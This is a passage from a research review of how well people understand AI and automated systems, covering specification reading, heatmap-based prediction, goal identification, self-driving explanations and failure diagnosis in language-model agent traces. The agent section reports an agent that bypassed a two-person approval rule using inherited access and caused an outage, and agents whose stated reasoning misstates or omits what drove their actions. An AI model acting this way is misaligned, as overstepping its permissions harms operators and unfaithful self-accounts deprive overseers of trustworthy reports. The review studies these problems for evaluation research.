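A single losing trajectory that obeys a specification therefore proves that the specification is invalid, but three winning trajectories do not prove that it is valid, because a fourth might lose. In the grid example, a participant could draw three slightly different routes through rows 1 and 2 that all obey the faulty specification and win.

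Drawing more winning routes would hardly help. If the robot can stay still or move in one of four directions at each step, there are 5³⁰ possible sequences of 30 moves (nearly a thousand billion billion), before the edges of the grid and the specification rule some out. To show that a specification is valid, a person needs a general argument, such as "it can never go above row 2, which is too far from the opponent, and it has to reach the goal in time". Software can show this by searching all the possibilities or checking a formal proof, but not by checking a handful of examples.

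So a trajectory is a checkable explanation only for the verdict "invalid". No losing trajectory obeys a valid specification, so software that enforces the rules should stop people from calling a valid one invalid. But it can't stop the more dangerous mistake of calling a faulty specification valid, since three winning trajectories may be easy to find.

Participants without feedback could submit any trajectory, and 34% of theirs broke the specification. Some of these were mistimed by only one step, while others ignored part of the specification or were too short to be meaningful. Trajectories that obeyed the specification were significantly more likely to accompany correct answers when the specification was valid, but incorrect answers when it was invalid.

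The structure of the task explains much of this pattern. A valid specification allows no losing trajectories, so a person who wrongly calls it invalid can't support the answer with a trajectory that obeys it. Someone who wrongly calls an invalid specification valid can usually choose from many winning trajectories. To be right about an invalid specification, participants had to find a losing trajectory that it allowed, and some seem to have drawn one that it prohibited.

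In the grid example, a participant might answer "invalid" and draw a trajectory that hits the opponent from row 5. Her answer is correct, but her explanation is wrong, because the specification forbids row 5. She would still succeed on identification accuracy, but not on a joint score, which for invalid specifications would require both the answer "invalid" and a trajectory that obeys the specification and loses. Researchers could calculate such a score automatically, which is rarely possible with free-text explanations.

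Even a correct losing trajectory is only part of an explanation. A participant may find one by trial and error, without knowing which part of the formula is wrong or how to fix it. The route through row 3 shows that the robot can lose, but the participant still has to work out that the limit should be 2. Participants also can't give an example when no trajectory satisfies the specification, as in some of Siu's problems.

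One participant in Hurley's study described imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and, if it couldn't, checking whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. This strategy suits the task well because it starts by looking for a way to lose, so the person doesn't stop at the first winning route.

### Training and better presentation

Siu and colleagues do not conclude that people should give up on reading specifications. Siu told MIT News that the way people see and work with them needs much more design work. People might also improve with training that lasts longer than one session, and Siu and colleagues suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and lawyers, who look for cases that break rules. They also summarise earlier experiments by Rick Vinter, in which years of experience with formal methods predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did.

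Hurley's experiment tested one form of training, and its result was inconclusive. A course lasting several weeks might have a larger effect. Hurley and colleagues also propose software that displays trajectories that only just obey a specification, which STL's robustness score makes possible. For the requirement to stay in row 3 or below, a route that never leaves row 2 has a robustness of 1, and a route that enters row 3 has a robustness of 0. Displaying the routes with the lowest scores would direct people's attention to row 3, but Hurley and colleagues have not tested whether this would help.

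Companies already use a related kind of example, the counterexamples produced by model checkers. A model checker is a program that tests whether a model of a system satisfies a specification. If the model doesn't, the program outputs a sequence of states that ends in a violation, and an engineer has to trace the violation back to its cause. This differs from Hurley's task because the software finds the bad behaviour and the person has to interpret it. The behaviour also violates the specification, whereas a losing trajectory in the grid game satisfies it.

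Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues studied such counterexamples at the engineering company Bosch (*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, 2023). Their tool names the inconsistent requirements and the components at fault, and highlights the relevant states and variables. Thirteen engineers familiar with formal methods tried it, and most said it gave them a better and quicker understanding than the model checker's output alone.

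That comparison is based on the engineers' opinions, which are weak evidence here because Siu's participants preferred a format that did not significantly improve their accuracy. The study also had no separate control group, so practice may account for some of the benefit. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021), which sets out the plan in advance, explains that a control group was impractical because engineers' time is expensive and few could take part. A stronger test would give half of the engineers only the raw counterexample and ask everyone to repair the requirements.

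Explanations in ordinary language might also help. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, taught students LTL and had them interpret formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model, then used what they learned to revise their instructions to the model. This design tests the descriptions more directly than a survey of preferences. But a student might correctly interpret a formula as "always in row 3 or below" and still not notice that row 3 is next to the opponent, so a test of interpretation can't replace a test of validation.

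Language alone may not be enough. The English format did not significantly raise accuracy in Siu's experiment, and Hurley and colleagues avoided full translations because Vinter's work suggested that such translations encourage people to rely on everyday reading habits instead of logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) cautions that a language model's descriptions may not be enough for developers without expertise in logic, and recommends a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

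Other researchers try to spare people from reading whole formulas. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, argue that it is often easier to decide whether a single trace (a record of a system's behaviour over time) is acceptable than to decide whether a specification captures all acceptable behaviour. Their software generates several candidate specifications from a written requirement and looks for traces that some candidates allow and others forbid. The user accepts or rejects each trace, and the software discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. Each answer removes about half of the candidates, so 16 candidates require about four answers. An earlier method that compared candidates in pairs could require up to 15.

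In the grid example, one candidate specification might set the limit at row 3 and the other at row 2. The software would show a route that enters row 3 beside the opponent, and the user would reject it. She would end up with the valid specification without having to explain what was wrong with the other one. But if she overlooked the opponent and accepted the route, the software would discard the valid specification and keep the faulty one. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), which presents a similar method, leaves a study with human users and mistaken labels to future work.

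## Can people who predict an AI's decisions state the rule or goal behind them?

People who work with a learned system usually have to infer its rules from its decisions and any explanations it displays. Researchers often use forward simulation to test whether people have inferred the rules, asking them to predict the system's decisions for new inputs. But people can predict decisions well without being able to state the rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues gave 51 people fully correct explanations of a simulated AI. Of the 23 who then correctly predicted at least 80% of its decisions, 12 named the pattern it used, nine named a wrong one and two named none.

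### Prediction as a test of understanding

Colin, Fel and colleagues argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output. They ran an online test based on this definition with 1,150 people, about 720 of whom passed the researchers' checks. Each participant learned to predict the decisions of one of three image classifiers. Most studied heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the classifier. The heatmaps came from six methods.

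In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions for seven new images. The heatmaps appeared only while participants were studying, because a heatmap can reveal the decision it is meant to explain. One comparison group saw no heatmaps. Another saw placebo heatmaps, which coloured whatever stood out in the image and were not based on the classifier.

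The score compares people who studied K images with explanations to people who studied them without:

Utility-K = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

One classifier was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background. It was wrong about half of the images in the study, so recognising the animals did not help participants predict its answers. Participants who had studied heatmaps from the best method, Grad-CAM, predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of its answers correctly in the three rounds, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for those without heatmaps. This gave Grad-CAM an overall utility of 1.34. Three methods significantly helped people predict a classifier of leaves, although the highest utility was only 1.13. No method helped with a classifier that often confused kit foxes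 with red foxes.

Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where the important features are but not what they are. If a heatmap colours an animal's ears, participants still have to work out whether the ears matter because they are pointed or because they are narrow. In support of this, the heatmaps were less useful when the coloured regions of the two classes looked more alike. But there were only three classifiers, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

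The study did not ask participants to state the rule. With the huskies and wolves, one person might have relied on snow and another on bright backgrounds, and their predictions could still have been almost identical.

Later studies have mostly not measured whether people can state an AI's rule or goal, according to Baer and colleagues' review of earlier work. Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect explanations made people worse at classifying birds, and Spitzer and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with architectural styles. Both studies measured how well people do a task with an AI's help or after receiving it, and those scores can fall because people trust the AI too much. Kares and colleagues (2026) compared three heatmap methods using ratings, tests of understanding and computed scores, and found that the best method depended on the type of measure.

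### A simulated AI with a known rule

Baer and colleagues wanted to find out how accurate a heatmap must be before it helps people predict. For this they had to know exactly what the AI's decisions depended on, so they simulated one. Each input was a curve of 200 points, made by adding two parts:

x = n + f

Here n is a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance. The other part, f, is zero except in one stretch of 30 points, where it adds a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The simulated AI always chose the class that matched this added feature. The random walk has peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not easily tell from the curve which peak or valley mattered.

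The heatmap coloured the stretch of the curve that mattered, but did not show whether it contained a peak or a valley. The position of the stretch was also unrelated to the class, so participants had to look at the curve itself. To make less accurate heatmaps, the researchers moved the coloured stretch left or right until it overlapped the true feature by 85%, 70% or 55%.

Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of one accuracy level. They predicted 20 decisions with feedback and then 20 more without it, and the heatmap stayed on the screen throughout. Baer and colleagues describe Colin's participants as also having explanations during the test, but Colin and colleagues removed the explanations at that stage. The difference matters because people who can see a heatmap may learn to read it without learning a rule they could apply to an image without one.

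| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

People with fully correct heatmaps had an average accuracy of .690, where guessing would give .50. They fell into two clusters, one that scored well and one that stayed near chance, so the average describes them poorly. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above .75. Less accurate heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI's decisions, rather than making everyone slightly worse. The study can't show why so many people failed even with fully correct heatmaps.

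Before collecting data, the researchers planned five comparisons between groups, with two tests for each. One test checked whether accuracy was significantly lower with the less accurate heatmaps. A non-significant result could mean only that the study was too small, so the other, a non-inferiority test, checked whether the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more (two extra mistakes in 20 predictions).

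| Heatmaps compared | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% with 100% | −.066 | −.148 to .017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% with 100% | −.146 | −.222 to −.070 | Significant drop |
| 55% with 100% | −.165 | −.240 to −.090 | Significant drop |
| 70% with 85% | −.081 | −.142 to −.019 | Significant drop |
| 55% with 70% | −.019 | −.070 to .032 | Drop of .10 or more ruled out |

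The comparison of 85% with 100% does not show whether small errors in a heatmap matter. They might make no difference, or they might lead people to make up to three extra mistakes in 20. Baer and colleagues call the three significant drops "meaningful", meaning that the true drop could be .10 or more. This does not establish that the drop is that large, and their best estimate for the comparison of 70% with 85% is only .081.

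The researchers take the last row as a sign that accuracy stops falling once heatmaps are bad enough, with a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. But people with the 70% heatmaps already scored .544, barely better than guessing. Ruling out a further drop of .10 is not very informative, because such a drop would have put the 55% group well below chance. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so we cannot tell whether the heatmaps misled people or were merely useless.

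### Accurate predictions and wrong rules

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. For the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, their answers and predictions can be combined in the same kind of table as identification and explanation, except that each person counts once:

| | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong pattern or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted at least 80%** | 12 | 11 |
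| **Predicted less than 80%** | 2 | 26 |

In a study that measured only prediction, 23 of the 51 people might have counted as understanding the AI. Requiring them to name the pattern as well would reduce that number to 12.

The 11 participants who predicted well without naming the right pattern had almost certainly learned something that worked. A person who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right, so usually nobody in a group of 51 guessers would do that well. The 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate picture of the AI's rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to describe it. Some may also have described it loosely. A participant who wrote that the curve was "going up" might have been looking at one side of a peak, but an answer about the trend counted as wrong.

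Nearly everyone who had a fully correct heatmap and could name the pattern could also use it to predict the decisions. When the heatmap was 85% correct, 17 people named the pattern, but only eight of them predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Baer and colleagues think the gap may be partly due to how answers were coded, because even a brief mention of "peaks" could count as naming the pattern. The task was also harder for these participants, because someone who knows that peaks matter may still pick the wrong one when the coloured stretch is slightly out of place.

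Participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding. Of those with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% agreed, although both groups predicted little better than chance. The correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from .28 to .43 for participants with fully correct heatmaps and were mostly close to zero for the others.

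Those low correlations are unsurprising for the two least accurate levels. Each person made 20 predictions, so guessing alone would produce scores with a standard deviation of about .11, and the actual figures were .131 and .125. Most of the differences between people in these groups were probably luck, which ratings could not be expected to predict. The 85% group is better evidence against the ratings. Its scores varied more (.179), so some people were better at predicting than others, but most of the ratings were still almost unrelated to accuracy.

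### Knowing a rule without being able to state it

Asking people to put what they have learned into words may be an unfair test. Fluent English speakers say "a big red bus", not "a red big bus", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Similarly, a participant may respond correctly to the shape of the curve under the heatmap without having a name for it. If so, some participants whose answers the coders marked wrong knew more than they could write down, and prediction was the fairer test.

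A remote operator who only has to stop a delivery robot in time has little need to state a rule. But a reviewer who reports a fault has to name something that a mechanic can inspect or a developer can change. If she can predict when the robot will come too close but can't say what those occasions have in common, her colleagues can act on her warnings but will have to find the cause themselves.

A wrong explanation can be worse than none. If someone in Baer's study told a developer that the AI went by the overall trend of the curve, the developer might spend a week removing trends from the data and leave the AI's actual rule untouched. Of the 11 accurate predictors who failed to name the right pattern, nine gave a definite but wrong answer that could have misled a developer in this way. Only two reported no pattern, as one might expect from people who can't put their knowledge into words.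 The nine may have made something up because the question seemed to require an answer, or they may have believed what they said.

Answers to a single question after the task show that more people can state the rule when the heatmaps are accurate, and that those who can state it usually predict well if the heatmap is fully correct. The answers can't show which rule a participant used for a particular curve, or whether they changed their mind during the task. They also don't separate people who never noticed the pattern from people who noticed it but described it badly. Baer and colleagues treat the answers as exploratory, and suggest follow-up interviews or asking participants to think aloud as they predict.

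*Rules or Weights?* reports a think-aloud study in which 24 people predicted an AI's decisions with and without an explanation on the screen. Some had learned the AI's rules as a decision tree, which checks one attribute of the input against a threshold, then another. When the tree was no longer visible, they recalled the first attribute and its threshold, applied the threshold, and went on to the next attribute. Some recalled the wrong attribute or threshold. One participant said she sometimes couldn't work out which attributes the tree had used.

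A researcher who hears this can tell a memory lapse from a wrong idea about the AI, even though either could produce the same wrong prediction. The experimenters partly guided the participants, though, and so did not report how accurate the predictions were. These participants had also seen the rule written out, whereas Baer's had to discover it. Thinking aloud during a task may not help someone who can't put the rule into words afterwards.

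Researchers could instead have participants in Baer's task show what they know without words, by redrawing part of a curve so that the AI would choose the other class. Someone who turns the highlighted peak into a valley knows what the decision depends on, whatever they call it, while someone who tilts the whole curve probably does believe that the AI decides by the trend.

### Is naming a goal an explanation?

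When an agent takes many actions in a row, people may need to know its goal more than its rule for any one decision. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward. One earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to lose a life as soon as possible.

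One hundred people then tried to identify the agents' goals from four types of explanation:

- a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during its training
- a chart and description of the rewards it expected over the next 40 time steps
- a sentence stating its next action
- a heatmap of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action

Participants answered four questions with each type of explanation. They chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The last two columns below combine the two highest and the two lowest confidence levels, respectively.

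| Explanation | Accuracy | When confident | When unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 57% | 38% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 35% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 28% | 33% |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 24% | 18% |

Participants did clearly better than guessing (25%) for all four goals only with the video. With the expected rewards, they were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, but only about 30% of the time about the other three. That agent's chart was easy to recognise because it was the only agent that expected negative rewards.

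Participants who saw the next action did best on the agent that was trying to survive, with 46.5% correct, but much of this may be due to a preference for that answer. They chose "survive" for 36% of all the questions about this type of explanation, so they would have been right about the surviving agent 36% of the time even if they had ignored what they saw. The same problem arises with people who tend to call specifications valid.

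Participants' confidence clearly tracked their accuracy only with the video. With the heatmap, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. They also rated the video and the next-action explanation almost equally for helping them understand the agent's goal (3.56 and 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5), even though the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Towers and colleagues report that participants in two earlier studies of agents with different rewards also performed poorly despite high confidence.

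The video has an advantage because it shows the agent playing. Someone who sees the agent chase ghosts can name its goal without learning anything about how it chooses its moves. The study had no comparison group that watched ordinary footage of the game, so it can't show how much choosing a similar situation from training helped.

Choosing a goal from a list is primarily identification, because the participant sorts the agent into one of four classes. As with other kinds of identification, a cue can be enough. A participant who sees minus signs in the chart and picks "lose a life" is a little like the reviewer who marks a clip "unsafe" because somebody jumped. Unlike the label "unsafe", however, a goal can also be a reason for the agent's moves.

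Researchers could test whether participants can use the goal as a reason by asking them about a particular move. For example, they could ask someone who chose "survive" why the agent turned left at a certain junction. A good answer might be that a ghost was approaching from the right, which explains the move by connecting it to the goal. A participant who can't make this kind of connection may only have labelled the agent.

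The reference answer is also somewhat doubtful. Towers and colleagues count the goal they rewarded in training as correct, but they acknowledge that the agents sometimes acted in ways that did not serve it well. If the dot-eating agent spent much of its time fleeing ghosts, a participant who chose "survive" might have described its behaviour accurately and still been marked wrong.

### A car that stops for a different reason

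Safety drivers sit behind the wheel of a self-driving car during tests and take over if something goes wrong. They need to predict what the car will do, but they can be wrong about its reasons without noticing as long as their predictions come true. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CW-Net that is meant to correct such beliefs. It displays concepts such as "close to cyclist" while the car drives. The car's planner, the software that chooses its path, has to base its choice on the same concepts, so that the explanation reflects the actual basis for the decision.

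In one test, a self-driving car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. Tomov is one of the study's authors and works for Motional, the company that tested the car.

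The driver's belief about the cone led to correct predictions until the researchers removed the cone. If every drive in the test had gone past the cone, the driver could have scored 100%. Forward simulation can expose a wrong reason only if the test includes cases in which that reason leads to a wrong prediction.

In a second case, the car always stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), the planner had actually chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system stopped the car when it got too close. Both explanations predict that the car will stop, but only the correct one implies that the driver cannot rely on the planner to avoid the cyclist. After seeing CW-Net's display, the driver became more cautious.

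This case also shows that the display does not cover every system that can brake the car. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, one of the displayed concepts triggered it, but here the emergency system did. The display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and the researchers used further analysis to establish why the car had braked. A driver who wants to explain the whole car's behaviour therefore has to know about systems outside the display.

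MIT News reports that in larger online studies using real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's predictions of how the car would behave. This does not show that they knew why the car behaved as it did, because the safety driver had also predicted correctly at first, but for the wrong reason.

People can also reject a wrong reason without knowing the right one. Someone who learns that the car still stops without the cone might suspect a shadow on the road, or have no idea why it stops. Researchers could test this by asking participants what the car would do if someone removed the cone, and why.

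## How do these questions apply to the records of language-model agents?

A language-model agent leaves a written record of its work, called a trace or log, which often includes its own account of why it took each step. A reviewer still has to find the important step and decide whether the agent's account is true. Three benchmarks, Who&When, TRAIL and MAST, provide scores for finding a faulty step or naming a type of error, but not for explaining why a particular step made a run fail.

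A trace usually contains the messages agents send one another, their calls to tools such as a web browser, the results of those calls, and the reasoning they write before acting. The traces studied in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) averaged more than 15,000 lines.

Suppose that the delivery company asks a team of agents to find the cheapest replacement for a robot's left-hand sensor. At step 4, the search agent opens a catalogue from two years ago. At step 7, a second agent compares the prices, and at step 9 a third recommends a sensor that is no longer on sale. The company could give a reviewer three tasks:

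- **Say whether the run failed.** It did, because nobody can buy the sensor.
- **Locate the agent and step responsible.** The search agent made the mistake at step 4.
- **Explain why that step caused the failure.** The catalogue was out of date, and no later agent checked whether the sensor was still on sale.

Locating the step narrows down the cause, as naming the failed action does for a robot. But a reviewer could correctly answer "search agent, step 4" while wrongly believing that the agent misread a price there.

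### Finding the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People designed one of these systems, Magentic-One, and an algorithm assembled the others. Because every run failed, the dataset can't test the first task.

The dataset's reference answer is the "decisive error", the mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let τ be the original run and τ′ the run after someone corrects agent i's mistake at step t. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The mistake is decisive if

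Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive one. The definition also assumes that every step after the correction is right. Read literally, it would make even a harmless slip at step 2 decisive, because correcting that slip would leave no other mistakes in the run. The annotators avoided this problem because they were asked to name the agent primarily responsible for the failure.

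Three experts on AI agents divided up the logs and recorded the agent, the step and a reason in plain language. They discussed the answers they were unsure of until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. Several agents often made mistakes in the same run, which made the task harder because the experts had to judge which mistake was the most serious.

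Zhang and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4o locate the errors in three ways. The figures below are averages over the two types of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the agents' task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
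| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's two main results, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, therefore come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent was less accurate than guessing for the step. Still, on Magentic-One's logs, the step it named was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time.

Newer results are better, but most of the steps identified are still wrong. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports 52% to 69% accuracy in identifying the agent and 23% to 38% in identifying the step, on the algorithm-generated systems with the whole log available at once. These logs have at most ten steps, and guessing would find the right step about 19% of the time.

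None of these scores uses the reasons the experts wrote down, so a tool that picked step 4 but wrongly blamed a misread price would get full marks. The scores do penalise a tool that just blames the last visible error, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes as confusing detection with cause. In the sensor example, the failure becomes visible at step 9, but the agent at that step was already working from wrong information.

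### Naming the type of error

A tool can also find the right step and misjudge what kind of error it contains. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) scores locating errors and categorising them both separately and together. Its dataset has 148 traces from agents that answer research questions or repair software. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. For each error, they recorded the location, category, evidence and impact, along with a short description. The categories include formatting errors, poor retrieval of information and invented tool results.

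Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They work for Deepchecks and tested the company's own framework, in which GPT-5.4 judges individual steps and looks for patterns across the trace. The joint score is the share of reported errors that match an annotated error in both location and category.

| Tool | Research: location | Research: joint | Software: location | Software: joint |
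|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of the models Deshpande and colleagues tested | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Deepchecks framework | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

Even with the framework, about a quarter of the correctly located errors had the wrong category. The framework's scores also need independent confirmation. Location and joint accuracy are shares of the errors a tool *reports*, so a tool could score well on both by reporting only obvious errors. The framework also had help from a separate model that translated its findings into TRAIL's categories, while the single models had to name the categories themselves.

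An error in TRAIL may not be why a run failed, because the dataset includes successful runs and many errors with little impact. The correct category can also leave out most of the explanation. "Poor retrieval" fits step 4 of the sensor search, but a developer couldn't learn from that label that the catalogue was old. The annotators' descriptions might include this, but TRAIL's location and category scores don't use those descriptions.

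MAST, Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, has 14 categories of failure, such as repeating steps, withholding information and ending a task too early. Six experts examined 150 traces to develop it. Three annotators then labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a kappa of .88. Kappa was .79 in a later round on two systems that were not used in this process, which is a fairer test. OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the 1,642 traces in the full dataset without human annotators, and its kappa with the experts was .77.

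People can agree on how to label a failure without agreeing on its cause. Cemri and colleagues point out that an agent may lack information because another agent withheld it, or because the agent itself ignored a message or lost track of the conversation. A labelled behaviour may also be present without having caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to a different set of agents and finds repeated steps in both successful and failed runs (71% and 59% respectively, with one model). Some failures have several interacting causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one run.

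Changing the system and running it again gives better evidence of a cause. In ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, one agent sometimes ended a conversation without agreement from the agent acting as chief executive. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive agent the final say, and report that this contributed to a 9.4% increase in successful tasks. The result suggests that the fault had caused some of ChatDev's earlier failures, but doesn't show which ones.

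A cause can also lie outside the agents' conversation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 reported incidents involving people and AI agents. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. It had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours. A reviewer who read only Kiro's messages might find the step that caused the outage without learning how the agent got that access.

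### Matching experts' categories

A company with thousands of failures may first want to know which kinds recur. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) automates this for robots and driving. One AI model uses images and other records to write a probable cause for each failure, and another groups these explanations and names the groups. The scores used in the paper could also suit agents' traces.

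For robots working in kitchens, Gupta and colleagues compared the groups with eight categories written by experts. A language model rated the similarity of each group i to each expert category j from 0 to 1. If Sᵢⱼ is this rating, L is the number of groups and N is the number of expert categories, then

- precision = (1/L) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ
- coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ

Precision takes each group's best match among the expert categories and averages the ratings. Coverage takes each expert category's best match among the groups. An invented example with two groups and three expert categories shows how they work:

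| | Failed grasp | Dropped object | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Handling failures** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Planning failures** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Precision is (1.0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.90, and coverage is (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.93. Both are high even though the first group combines two problems that the experts kept apart.

Gupta and colleagues' system scored 0.920 for precision and 1.000 for coverage. These scores measure how well its category descriptions match those of experts, not whether each failure is in the right category. A group called "dropped objects" could match an expert category perfectly and still contain a video in which the robot never picked anything up. Even a correctly grouped video may need further explanation, since one robot may drop a pot because its grip is weak and another because it hits a cupboard.

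The researchers tested the explanations of individual failures separately. A language model compared them with the experts' reasons and judged 76% correct for simulated robots and 57% for real ones. So the system recovered every expert category but gave the wrong cause for many individual failures. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations.

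The groups can still be useful. In another test, the researchers used them to decide where an office navigation robot needed more training data. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, but only to 34% when they collected the same amount of data evenly across the building. Similarly, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent in Magentic-One that made decisive errors most often, though they were often wrong about individual runs. This may be enough for a developer deciding what to work on first.

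### The agent's own explanation

Expert annotation takes a long time, but the agent's stated reasoning is an unreliable substitute for it as the reference answer, because agents don't always do what they write. In one of Deshpande and colleagues' traces, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, and then ran code that only printed the task. Mismatches between reasoning and action make up 13.2% of the failures in MAST's dataset.

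A careful reviewer can spot these mismatches because the reasoning and the action are both in the trace. Reasoning that fits the action but did not lead to it is harder to spot. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) summarises 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues changed the input to language models in ways that affected their answers. The models' stated reasoning was plausible but did not mention the changes, so someone who read only the reasoning would have had no sign that anything was missing.

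If the agent's account of its reasoning were the reference answer, a reviewer could score 100% by copying it, while one who worked out that the real cause was different would get no marks. The score would measure how well people had read the account, whether or not it was true.

Researchers therefore need evidence that does not come from the agent's description of itself. Suppose the search agent wrote at step 4, "I am opening the current catalogue because it is the first result." The record of the tool call would show that the catalogue was two years old. To test the stated reason, researchers could change the order of the search results and see whether the agent still opened the same catalogue. To test whether the old catalogue caused the failure, they could replace it with a current one and replay the rest of the run, as *ReplayRCA* does with a corrected action. Both tests would need several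 runs with and without the change. Researchers can still use the agent's statement for ideas about what to test.

Consulting more AI models is a weaker check. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models can give different detailed causes for the same failure even when they have the same information and definitions.

### Testing the people who read the traces

The scores for Who&When and TRAIL measure how well AI tools match people's annotations, not how well a new reviewer would do or whether a displayed explanation would help. Madvil and colleagues' framework gives a written rationale for each judgement, but its benchmark scores can't show whether a developer who reads it understands the failure.

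Raval and colleagues come close to this question in their study of language models that explain the decisions of an agent controlling electricity generation. They assume that a fluent but wrong explanation would mislead an operator, but they ran no study with operators to test this or to score operators' reasons. They suggest that even a small study would help, with about ten people trying to identify the traces that contain corrupted data.

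That study would measure identification. To measure explanation as well, the researchers could ask each person what was wrong with the data and how that affected the agent's decision. They would also need a group that saw the same traces without the language model's explanations, and some traces with nothing wrong in them. Otherwise they could not tell whether the explanations had misled people or the corruption was hard to notice.

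## How do researchers test whether the measure is valid?

A score is valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Researchers cannot compare a score with understanding itself, so they work out what results to expect if the score is valid and look for results that contradict those expectations. Agreement between coders does not show that a score is valid, because two coders might consistently reward participants for copying phrases from the display.

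Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, distinguish two kinds of validity that matter here. A question has face validity if it plainly refers to what it is meant to measure. "What made the robot pass so close?" has face validity as a test of explanation. Construct validity depends on whether a test fits a theory of the ability. If explanation accuracy measures the ability to explain, the theory predicts at least five things:

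| The score should | Evidence against the measure |
|---|---|
| Rise as displayed explanations become more informative | People who see the cause of a failure score no higher than people who see only the failed action |
| Stay flat with placebo explanations | A placebo raises scores above those of people with no explanation |
| Separate trained from untrained people | Experienced robot mechanics score no higher than new reviewers |
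| Relate to other tests of understanding | People who explain well do no better when they predict or intervene |
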